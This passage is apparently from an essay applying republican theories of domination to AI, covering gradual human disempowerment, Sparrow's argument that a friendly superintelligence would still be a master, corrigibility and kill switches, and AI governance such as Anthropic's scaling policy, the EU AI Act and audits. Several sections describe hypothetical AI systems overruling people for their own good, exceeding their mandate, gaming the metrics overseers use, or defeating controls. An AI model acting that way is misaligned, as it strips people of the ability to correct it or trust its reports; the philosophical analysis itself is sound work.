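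Lovett defends this way of thinking with an example from 2010. A few masters dominate many slaves on an island, then repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may still be malnourished, but Lovett says that nobody dominates them any longer. This seems right, but the masters might leave a machine behind. If it is an electric fence that nobody can switch off, the islanders are trapped without having a master. If it is an AI that tracks anyone who tries to leave and blocks every new route they find, it would be strange to say that the masters' departure had freed the islanders. Lovett can accept this as long as he counts the AI as an agent.

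Others deny that domination requires an agent. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, imagines a mugger pointing a gun at someone walking through a park. In a sexist society, the mugger could overpower men and women alike, but she says the men are not dominated, because the law would effectively punish anyone who attacked them. The women lack that standing whether or not a mugger ever enters the park. She calls this systemic domination, a disempowerment that people suffer "over and beyond their relation to a particular dominator". Sparks and Jayaram concede that, if she is right, republicans have no special reason to prefer automated systems to officials, because taking an official's will out of a decision would leave the unequal standing in place.

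Gädeke's account could apply to the screening programs if, for example, they shut out recent immigrants and the law gave immigrants no way to object. It fits less well if the rising minimum affects people from every group and all of them can complain on equal terms. The account is also hard to apply to a rogue AI agent. An agent that stole the door codes would at first resemble the mugger, since any court would order someone to shut it down. If nobody could carry out the order, everyone would lose the protection that the men in the park have. But society would not have given the agent higher standing, so it isn't clear that Gädeke would call its power domination.

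Radical republicans, who want to change economic structures as well as restrain particular masters, say that those structures can dominate. They accept that a digital platform company like Google can dominate people, but pay more attention to the conditions that put it in that position, which would remain even if its executives were replaced. Investors tolerate years of losses because a successful platform may take the whole market. Each new user makes the platform more useful to the others, until even governments rely on it, as several European governments relied on Google and Apple for contact-tracing apps during the pandemic.

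The political theorist Michael Thompson adds the idea of constitutive domination, a power to shape people's norms and habits until they accept an arrangement as normal. Clicking "accept" on every privacy notice might be a small example. But Thompson's account requires a select group of people who shape norms in their own interest, so it fits a platform and its owners better than a collection of AI systems that no one runs.

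William Clare Roberts's reading of Karl Marx, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, comes closer to a case of domination by nobody. On this reading, market forces dominate because everyone has to produce whatever is most profitable or lose out to those who do. A producer can challenge a competitor with a better or cheaper product, but doing so only reinforces the market. The landlords are in a similar position. One who kept his minimum at 600 out of kindness would attract all the applicants the others had rejected, and might have to give up before he changed anything.

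### Complaints without a culprit

In Pettit's view, the woman with 640 points can still have grounds for complaint. He thinks every injustice gives someone such grounds, even when there is no offender to complain about. The ten landlords, for instance, may only have installed a popular program. The complaint may instead be addressed to a bystander who can put things right, usually the state. It could build more homes, for example, or forbid landlords to tie their minimum to the local average. Pettit warns against a "moralistic temptation" to turn every complaint into an indictment, because he thinks politics should be more about understanding and rebuilding institutions than about censuring wrongdoers.

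This draws on a distinction Pettit made in *On the People's Terms* between hindrances that invade freedom and hindrances that only vitiate it. A hindrance invades a person's freedom when it subjects her choice to someone else's will. It vitiates her freedom when it takes away the means she needs to make a choice but doesn't put anyone else in charge of that choice. Illness, poverty and storms can vitiate freedom, and so can obstacles that other people create by accident. Pettit wants the state to help with both kinds of hindrance, but only invasion puts a person in a position like a slave's.

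The rising minimum vitiates the woman's freedom to choose where she lives. The AI that postpones repairs when tenants protest invades the tenants' freedom, if we count it as an agent. The rising minimum could also leave the woman with a master if an eleventh landlord discovers that nobody else in town will accept her, as the storm did when only one neighbour owned a boat.

Critics can fairly object that a housing market is not much like a storm because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people make laws, norms and institutions and could have made them differently. The state also helps sustain the market by enforcing the leases and property rights that the landlords rely on. Pettit's account can accommodate this objection, because he includes inadequate laws among the things people may hold the state to account for. But then much depends on whether the state has any reason to listen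 to them.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence over society without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. Firms, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can withhold their work, money or military service have some influence even without a vote. If AI does the work more cheaply, each firm and ministry has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may fall behind. People could then lose their influence through many separate decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

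A tax protest could lose its force if AI companies replace workers as a government's main source of revenue. Suppose workers' taxes supply 60% of the revenue. If half the workers refuse to pay, the government loses 30% of its revenue and will struggle to pay its police. If AI companies later supply nearly all the revenue and workers only 6%, the same protest costs the government 3%.

How likely this is depends heavily on how fast and how far AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People in some countries could also keep their votes and use them to tax the AI companies. But the scenario is still a good test for theories of domination, because it could happen without anyone intending harm.

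Republican theorists can explain the early part of this process without any new concept. In Pettit's theory, the people's readiness to resist keeps a government in check. If ministers and officials still make the decisions but no longer have to worry about strikes or unpaid taxes, they can do more at will. This is a familiar kind of public domination, which AI has made easier.

Suppose that later the ministers themselves can't depart from what their AI systems recommend, because they no longer understand the alternatives and other countries would overtake them if they slowed down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 survey of how such disasters might unfold, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. In its example, AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive.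 For Pettit, this would vitiate freedom on an enormous scale, but it would invade freedom only if some person, group or AI agent had the power to interfere at will.

The philosopher Adam Bales names the other losses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, not about humans losing it gradually, though he agrees that a world too complex for humans to understand or shape would disempower them in a way. He uses "domination" for cases where AI systems have illegitimate power over people, including unused power of the sort that concerns the philosopher Robert Sparrow. "Incapacitation" means that people lose the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. "Disenfranchisement" means that humanity loses influence over how civilisation develops.

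People can suffer one of these without the others. Lovett's islanders have no master once theirs leave, though they may be too hungry to build much of a life. People could live well on generous food and housing provided by machines and still have no influence over the future. Gradual disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, followed by incapacitation if things go badly.

| Account | People whose institutions no longer need them |
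|---|---|
| Pettit | Dominated if officials, owners or AI agents can interfere at will. Otherwise their freedom is vitiated, and they have a complaint against the state |
| Gädeke | Dominated if laws and norms give them an inferior standing. A loss that everyone shares equally is harder to classify |
| Thompson | Dominated if a select group shapes norms and habits in its own interest |
| Roberts's reading of Marx | Dominated by competition, even if no one benefits from it |
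| Kolodny | Not inferior to any machine or institution, but perhaps to the humans who own or run them |
| Bales's categories | Disenfranchised, and possibly incapacitated |

Pettit's answer is the clearest about who holds power, and it doesn't count every serious misfortune as domination. But it relies on the state to hear complaints about harms that have no culprit. In the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, the state is one of the institutions that no longer need people. People could still complain to the state, but it would have little to lose by ignoring them.

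## Whether people could be free under a benevolent superintelligence

A state that no longer needs its people may stop listening to them. But an AI that had taken over the state's work might still look after them very well if it cared about them. It could cure their diseases, prevent their wars, and protect them from violent husbands and corrupt officials. If nobody could remove the AI, republicans would have to say whether the people in its care were free.

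Writers on this question usually have in mind a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Some researchers expect one to emerge through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI slightly cleverer than its makers designs a still cleverer one, which does the same in turn. Such a system would almost certainly count as an agent in Pettit's sense, so republicans couldn't treat it as a natural force, like the weather, that can limit what people do without dominating them.

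### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, people would survive at their sufferance. If we were lucky, he added, they might "decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have concluded that we need to make future AI friendly, so that it goes on caring about human interests. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not be enough:

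1. People are free only if no other agent can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice and defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. If it were friendly, it would not want to harm people, but only its own wishes would hold it back.
4. An agent that only its own wishes hold back can interfere at will.
5. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, as a pet is unfree in a kind owner's house.
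6. Freedom matters enough to give us strong reason not to create such a master.

He concludes that if AI research really might lead to a superintelligence, we have strong reason to halt that research.

Sparrow takes the second premise from his opponents. He says it is an "article of faith" among writers on superintelligence that such a system could outwit anyone who tried to limit its power. Someone who expects people to stay in control can reject the premise, but then has less reason to worry about whether the AI is friendly. Sparrow has no firm opinion on whether anyone will ever build a superintelligence.

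Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares the decision to build a superintelligence with the decision to board a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. They would stay at home, whatever the odds, if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days. If Sparrow is right, a friendly superintelligence is like that hijacking. The comparison assumes that staying at home isn't worse, as it might be for someone fleeing a war.

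### Power that is hostage to reason

Under Pettit's 1997 definition, which Sparrow uses, power is arbitrary unless it is forced to track people's interests. A defender of friendly AI could say that its power wouldn't be arbitrary because it would interfere only in our interests, but nothing would force it to do so. Sparrow adds that people must be able to contest and resist the power.

He says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's infrastructure and predicts that the sea will flood a fishing town within thirty years. The residents vote to stay. The AI explains its forecast in plain language and listens to everyone who objects, so it is willing to reason with them. To meet his condition, it would also have to give way if they remained unconvinced.

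Sparrow thinks a government must eventually give way to its citizens because they could overthrow it, whereas a superintelligence could move the town despite their objections. He accepts that AI can help people as a kind of executive, finding efficient ways to carry out their decisions. But if it were strong enough to ignore them, they would still depend on its willingness to stay in that role.

The ability to overthrow a government is a demanding standard, since hardly any town could overthrow its national government. Pettit's theory requires only that citizens can deter abuses by resisting together. Even collective resistance would do little to restrain a superintelligence that ran everything itself, because it would not need people's labor or taxes.

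Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. He says that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into its security cameras won't reassure us that it sees us as equals. People would have a strong incentive to please the AI, as dogs and cats please us so that we feed them. People would also find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI might respond.

Sparrow treats the eyeball test as a way to find out whether people feel dominated, assuming that they usually judge their relationships accurately. That is risky here. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people are "happy slaves" of an AI that decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. They might pass the test because they could look into the AI's cameras without fear. Pettit's own version is safer because it doesn't depend on how people feel. Sparrow could agree, since he thinks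 that even people who weren't afraid would live as they do only because the AI allowed it.

### Four kinds of friendly AI

The simplest kind of friendly AI is kind now but could change. It lets the fishing town stay because it respects such votes, though it might stop respecting them next year. Only its current attitude protects the residents, so it clearly has uncontrolled power over them. Sparrow expresses no doubt about this case.

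If it were certain that the AI would never want to harm people, it would take away almost no freedom on the probability view, which measures freedom by how likely interference is. Sparrow thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. But he is less sure about this case, and admits that it pushes republican intuitions about liberty, and our understanding of free will and possibility, "to their limits".

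The answer may depend on what makes it certain that the AI won't harm people. If the AI only has a very steady character, it resembles Kramer's gentle giant, and republicans don't count good character as a constraint. The case is different if the AI's design makes it unable to want to harm people.

Sparrow thinks that for people to be free, the AI would have to be unable to want to harm them. It isn't obvious that he is entitled to say this, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. But being unable to form that wish would be the kind of disabling inner obstacle that Pettit does count as reducing domination.

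Sparrow finds it unclear whether an AI with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he fears that hardwiring its motives would make its mistakes about our interests permanent. Luck answers the doubt about agency well by pointing out that most people can't bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

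The worry about mistakes is harder to answer. An AI built to be incapable of wanting to harm anyone might still move the fishing town against the residents' will because it believed it was rescuing them. It could not hurt them for its own ends, but it would still have an uncontrolled power to overrule them for their own good. Pettit counts such paternalism as domination. To leave people free, the design would also have to stop the AI from overruling them.

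The last kind of AI is corrigible, meaning that people can reliably correct it or switch it off. Sparrow says little about this kind because he assumes that a superintelligence could defeat such controls. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, similarly calls the "kill switch" a comfort "only while machines remain fallible".

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers how a superintelligence might remain correctable. It might value accepting correction, or reason that it should keep people's trust. Its architecture might prevent it from bypassing its controls, though nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to bypass them, but then it would hardly have the capabilities that made people worry about superintelligence.

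For a republican, an AI that obeys the switch because it values correction is like a master who has sincerely promised to free any slave who asks, since he still decides whether to keep the promise. Only a switch that works without the AI's consent takes away its uncontrolled power, and that power may then pass to the people who hold the switch. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that having some humans control such an AI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree.

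| Kind of AI | Whether uncontrolled power remains | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Kind but able to change | Yes | How likely it is to change, which matters on the probability view |
| Certain never to want to harm people | Yes, according to Sparrow | Whether "it could if it wanted to" still means much |
| Unable to want to harm people | It can't harm them at will, but may still overrule them for their own good | Whether anyone could build it, and whether its idea of harm would be right |
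| Correctable by people | Not in the AI, if the switch works without its consent, but perhaps in whoever holds the switch | Whether any switch would work on a superintelligence |

### Contesting a ruler who is far more capable

Even if the switch works, people have to know when to use it. Rost argues that theories of government assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Pettit's theory relies on it because people must be able to tell when a decision is worth contesting.

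Central bankers, for example, know more about monetary policy than most legislators do, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers with help from staff economists, and appoint different ones. If the bankers are secretive, legislators can still judge them by the inflation rate and replace them. Rost thinks that under a superintelligence all these checks would weaken together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. Three independent checks that each miss one abuse in ten will all miss the same abuse only once in a thousand cases, but if they always miss the same abuses, one in ten will get past all three.

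Better tools might reveal how the AI reached a decision, but Rost points out that they wouldn't help if no human could follow the reasoning. People couldn't safely judge the AI by its results either, because it might anticipate how they would measure success and influence the figures.

He also describes how an AI with a limited mandate might come to govern more and more. Legislatures might give it new tasks because it had done earlier ones well. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency and win approval afterwards. It could also point out, truthfully, that its tasks were hard to separate from everyone else's. The Roman republic took a similar risk when it appointed a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Rost's example is Cincinnatus, who in 458 BC resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and then resigned. But Cincinnatus lived among people who could have punished him if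 he had stayed in power.

Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming an institution. Rost says that if the AI's power comes simply from being more capable than people, such reform has no target. He thinks we need new theory to explain what it would mean to contest such a ruler.

His conclusion follows partly from his definition, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to undermine the usual checks. People can also contest a decision without understanding how anyone reached it. A patient with no medical training can complain that a surgeon removed the wrong leg, and the fishing town's residents would notice if the AI moved them. They would be much less able to contest interference they couldn't detect. If the AI persuaded them to leave by showing them a slanted forecast, they would think they had decided for themselves.

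Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another. That could satisfy Pettit's 1997 test if each forced the others to respect human interests. But people would then be like the woman whose trustee answers to auditors she can't influence, so they would still be unfree by the 2012 test. The AIs might also stop competing and come to an agreement.

### Luck's comparison with God

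Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but asks whether Sparrow's premises prove too much. If we should want to be free, and therefore want nothing to exist that could interfere with us at will, then it seems we shouldn't want God to exist either. Luck addresses this objection to "pro-theists", people who would like God to exist whether or not they believe God does.

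He borrows a fairly minimal idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes an agent that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such an agent is also perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and nothing irrational would stop it from taking that action. The argument requires only that this God could intervene in the world, even if it never does.

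Luck finds no difference between God and the AI that would rescue the pro-theist. God is benevolent, but Sparrow has already said that benevolence is not enough. God might consult people before acting, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disliked the result. God can't want anything immoral, but people don't usually think this prevents God from being an agent. And no one could look God in the eye as an equal.

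A republican could accept the conclusion and hope that no such God exists. Luck doesn't discuss one difference between God and a superintelligence, which is that people can choose whether to build a superintelligence. Sparrow is asking what researchers should do, and a company that created a superintelligence would impose a master on billions of people who hadn't agreed to it.

Theists could also reply that a God who can't want anything immoral would leave us free, just as Sparrow thinks an AI unable to act against our interests would. But a good God might still flood the fishing town for a good enough reason, and the residents would have no control over which reasons were good enough. So the reply works only if God's goodness also rules out overriding people.

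### Whether we should want to be completely free

Luck's own solution is to give up the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a friendly AI helping people transform themselves with new technology. They slowly become decadent and, to protect their luxuries, decide to attack any alien civilisation that might rival them. Humanity then goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life, unless the AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks it is plainly better for the AI to have the power to stop them, even though it then dominates them.

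He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as we can be under a power that would interfere only when interfering was right. He finds some support in ordinary parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing their power completely would sacrifice care and intimacy that children need more than freedom from that power.

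The story about aliens shows that it can be right to stop people from doing what they want. Republicans accept this, and they support laws that stop one group from dominating another, provided those subject to the laws share control over them. Nobody controls Luck's AI, and it could just as easily stop a harmless vote in the fishing town. The story makes the AI's power look attractive by describing a case where it decides correctly. The aliens need protection from humanity, but they would be more secure if they had some control over whoever protected them.

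Parenting is a weak comparison because a parent's power shrinks as the child grows up, and a court can take the child away if the parent abuses that power. A superintelligence would rule adults permanently, with no court above it. Luck acknowledges important differences between the cases and says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

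Replying briefly to Luck in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more problematic if we don't. They are surely right that ignorance makes it worse, because people who can't tell why an AI interferes can't tell whether it does so for the right reasons.

On Pettit's account, people can be "rightly dominated" without contradiction, because he wants to establish who is dominated before asking what is just. Luck can therefore agree with Sparrow that people would lose freedom and still deny that this would be bad. The phrase may sound like a contradiction because theorists tend to regard domination as a kind of unjust power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

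### One master or many

Luck's position is more persuasive if we compare the AI with the masters people already have. A superintelligence might protect workers from their employers, wives from their husbands and subjects from their dictators. If it ended all these kinds of domination, people might reasonably think it worth having one master they could never remove.

In 1997, after describing the institutions of a republic, Pettit raised the possibility that human beings couldn't sustain them and that only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore differ from Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be rhetorical. The remark gives little support to rule by a single AI, because the institutions Pettit had in mind let citizens contest what officials do. They could include an incorruptible official but not a ruler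 nobody could remove.

It is also doubtful that there would be less domination overall. Republicans have no agreed way of adding it up, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and 2 million of them have a human master who can interfere at will in half of their basic liberties. If we multiply the number of people by the share of their liberties that someone can interfere with, the total is:

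2 million × 0.5 = 1 million

A superintelligence frees them all from their human masters but can interfere with every basic liberty of every adult:

10 million × 1 = 10 million

On this measure, domination has increased tenfold. For it to fall instead, the AI's power would have to count for less than a tenth as much as a human master's, perhaps because its design made most kinds of interference very difficult. Republicans would say that the AI dominates people even if, as its supporters may argue, it is far less likely than a violent husband to use its power. That lower likelihood would be a good reason to prefer the AI, but it is an argument from the probability view.

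The protection would also depend on the AI's goodwill. A plantation owner who forbids his overseer to whip anyone helps the slaves greatly, but he can withdraw the order. Republican theorists trust a powerful state to protect people only if citizens share control of it, and no human would share control of the superintelligence.

Pettit quotes Kolodny's description of the rival ideal as "having no other individual as master". Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be superiors, so an AI that abolished every hierarchy among humans could achieve this ideal completely. People who find that hard to believe have some reason to think that something besides subordination to other humans is wrong with having a master.

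Even if people under the AI were unfree, they wouldn't necessarily be worse off overall. According to *The Republic Old and New*, an account of the revival of republican thought, freedom as non-domination is not meant to be the only value in life. A woman who lives under a dictator and can't feed her children might gain a great deal from a friendly superintelligence. She already has a master she can't realistically remove, and the AI would be a kinder one. A citizen of a well-run democracy might gain new medicines and a longer life, but would lose her share in government.

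Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he wants us to see this as a threat rather than a promise. His argument gives good reason to think that people would be unfree under most kinds of friendly superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they should always refuse to live under one.

The case for accepting also assumes that the AI would be impartial. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the most powerful AIs are likely to serve states that want more international influence, rather than humanity as a whole. Such an AI might end private domination in one country while helping its government to dominate all the others. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in choosing an AI's character. Some humans would have more control over an AI built to be subordinate,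 but people could also push it into unsafe behaviour more easily. If virtuous and extremely capable AIs shared the world with us, whether we flourished "would not be entirely up to us".

People would also be making the choice for everyone born later. Human masters die, and people have overthrown kings and abolished slavery by law. If one generation voted to accept a superintelligence that nobody could remove, and its grandchildren regretted this, they could ask the AI to step down but could not force it to.

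## What control would make dependence on AI compatible with freedom

People can still force today's AI companies and public agencies to act, whereas they could only ask an irremovable superintelligence to step down. Republicans therefore ask what control would let people rely on AI without being at anyone's mercy, rather than concluding that people must stop relying on it. Pettit has worked out an answer for the state, and much of it also applies to companies.

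### Pettit's conditions of popular control

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) imagines someone who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad. She gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. If she begs for it on a Friday and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her terms.

Citizens can't individually set terms for the state. They didn't create it, they share it with millions of others, and they will never all agree on the terms. Pettit thinks they can still share control of it equally. In *Democratic influence*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) divides control into influence and direction. IEET, a technology think tank, explains the difference using Pettit's example of a man waving his arms in the middle of the road. The man influences the traffic, because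 drivers slow down or swerve, but he can't direct it unless they recognise his signals.

Pettit (2012), in *Democratic control*, the next chapter, gives the conditions that popular control has to meet:

- Influence is individualised. Everyone has an equal share in it, and any citizen can contest a decision.
- It is unconditioned, so it doesn't depend on the rulers' willingness to listen. Pettit relies here on citizens who are ready to resist.
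- It is efficacious, which requires protecting it from private lobbies and from politicians' wish to win the next election.
- It pushes the government in a direction acceptable to everyone who is prepared to live with others as equals.

Pettit suggests a "tough-luck test" for judging whether control is effective enough. If a zoning decision lowers the value of a woman's house, she should be able to regard it as bad luck without suspecting that someone has used their power against her.

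Pettit also imagines a state run by a committee that always decides on grounds everyone accepts as relevant. Its decisions may be excellent, but the committee still dominates the citizens because nothing forces it to decide that way. He would subject it to competitive elections, limits on the influence of the rich, independent audits, challenges in the courts and the media, and a constitution that is hard to amend.

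An AI company with a conscientious ethics team is in much the same position as the committee. Its customers don't elect its directors, and they may not need to. But Pettit's conditions suggest asking who can revoke any safeguard against the company's power, and who can invoke it. If the company can revoke it alone, people still depend on the company's goodwill. If the person affected can't invoke it, she has to hope somebody else will act for her.

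A safeguard can pass both tests and still be a bad one. The Dutch parents could go to court, but until 2019 the highest court upheld the rule that was ruining them. Citizens need to be able to change bad laws, so a safeguard should be possible to revoke, as long as the powerful party can't revoke it on its own.

### Voluntary promises

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

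The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It calls the goals in its own safety roadmap "not hard commitments", but it promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review these reports.

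Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

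Anthropic dropped the pledge without needing anyone else's agreement, though it may have had good reasons for doing so. While the pledge lasted, someone who believed that Anthropic had reached the point where it had promised to stop could complain but could not make it stop.

Republicans give little weight to self-restraint because even a kind master can change his mind. Anthropic's argument gives them another reason to doubt it, since it implies that competition can prevent even a company that sincerely wants to restrain itself from doing so. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

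On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), lists four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor is to assess both, and an independent board committee is to oversee all three.

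The external auditor makes the Accord look stronger than it is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can apparently choose an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year. It can also abandon the Accord without breaking any law, and a customer can't insist on an audit.

Such promises may still make harm less likely, which counts in their favour on the probability view. They also give outsiders a standard for judging a company. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deceptive, though customers can't force the agency to bring a case.

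Promises can also lead to laws. According to GovAI, laws in California and New York and the EU's AI Act built on policies like Anthropic's. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. However, a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

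Joint promises are also risky, because companies that can agree on how fast to develop AI may also be able to agree on terms that favor them over their customers. The companies that signed the Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Enforceable law and outside audits

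The EU's AI Act gives a public body, the European Commission, the power to check on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Since August 2025, these providers have had duties under the Act, including documenting how they trained their models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

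An AI provider can't revoke the European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act, though it can lobby the people who could amend the Act. Individuals have more difficulty invoking these powers than companies and scientific experts do. A company that builds products on a provider's model can complain to the Commission's AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks, but an ordinary user who suspects that a chatbot is misleading her can't force the Commission to investigate.

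Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires an independent third party to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Unlike the signatories of the Accord, developers covered by the law can't choose to go without an auditor.

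Congress could still override the law. By late November, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill originally would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, risk transparency and incident reports. One of its two sponsors later proposed letting stricter state laws stand but had not yet released the full text.

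*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which a trade group's chief executive warned that conflicting state rules would be hardest on small businesses. That is a real drawback of state laws in general, but a weaker objection to SB 315, because the law covers the most advanced models, from companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

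The law also has a narrow purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes. An audit may therefore find excellent protection against biological weapons without showing whether the freelance translator's provider can close her account out of spite. A law against domination by AI companies would also have to cover access, prices and hidden changes.

Audits of a chatbot's answers could help with hidden changes, but they wouldn't find everything. Suppose an auditor reads 300 answers chosen at random and recognises every slanted one. If the provider slants 1% of its answers, the chance that the auditor sees at least one is:

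1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 95%

If the provider slants only one answer in 10,000, perhaps those it gives to a few journalists, the chance is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ = about 3%

To find a bias aimed at a few people, auditors would also need to see the hidden instructions and filters that the provider applies to particular accounts. This access is the main drawback of serious audits, because each outsider who has it could leak customers' conversations or the company's secrets. Auditors also need to be competent. Crowell & Moring mention new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for companies to hire incompetent ones.

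### Rights to explanation and appeal

A woman whose bank rejects her loan application needs a safeguard she can use herself. A Colorado law gives people in her position some rights over decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the bank must explain the decision and the AI system's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days. She can correct inaccurate personal data and ask a human to reconsider. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and may not simply defer to the system.

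The bank has to offer this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The applicant can correct her income if the bank recorded it wrongly, but her right to correct data doesn't cover the score itself. And the reviewer may work for the bank, so the applicant, like a courier who loses her account, may still need an outside tribunal.

The law's history shows how a safeguard can disappear before anyone uses it. It replaced a broader 2024 Colorado law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination but never took effect. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced the earlier law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the US Justice Department. Enforcement of the new law may also be delayed, because a federal court has temporarily barred the state's attorney general from bringing cases.

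In the EU, a person can already contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects her and demand that a human intervene. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. She can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Either protects her more than a review inside the bank, but she still has to know that the score exists and have time to pursue the case.

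The main cost is staff time. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and rejects 10% of them. If one in five rejected applicants asks for a review that takes two hours, the lender needs:

100,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 4,000 hours

That is two or three full-time employees. The cost seems reasonable for loans but would be excessive for a service that makes millions of trivial decisions a day. The right should therefore depend on how much a decision affects someone's basic liberties.

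### Portability and competition

The translator would be more secure if she could take her work to a competitor. EU data protection law lets people obtain the personal data they have given a service in a form that another service can read. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Such rules can make it easier for her to leave, though she would still have to learn how a new model behaves.

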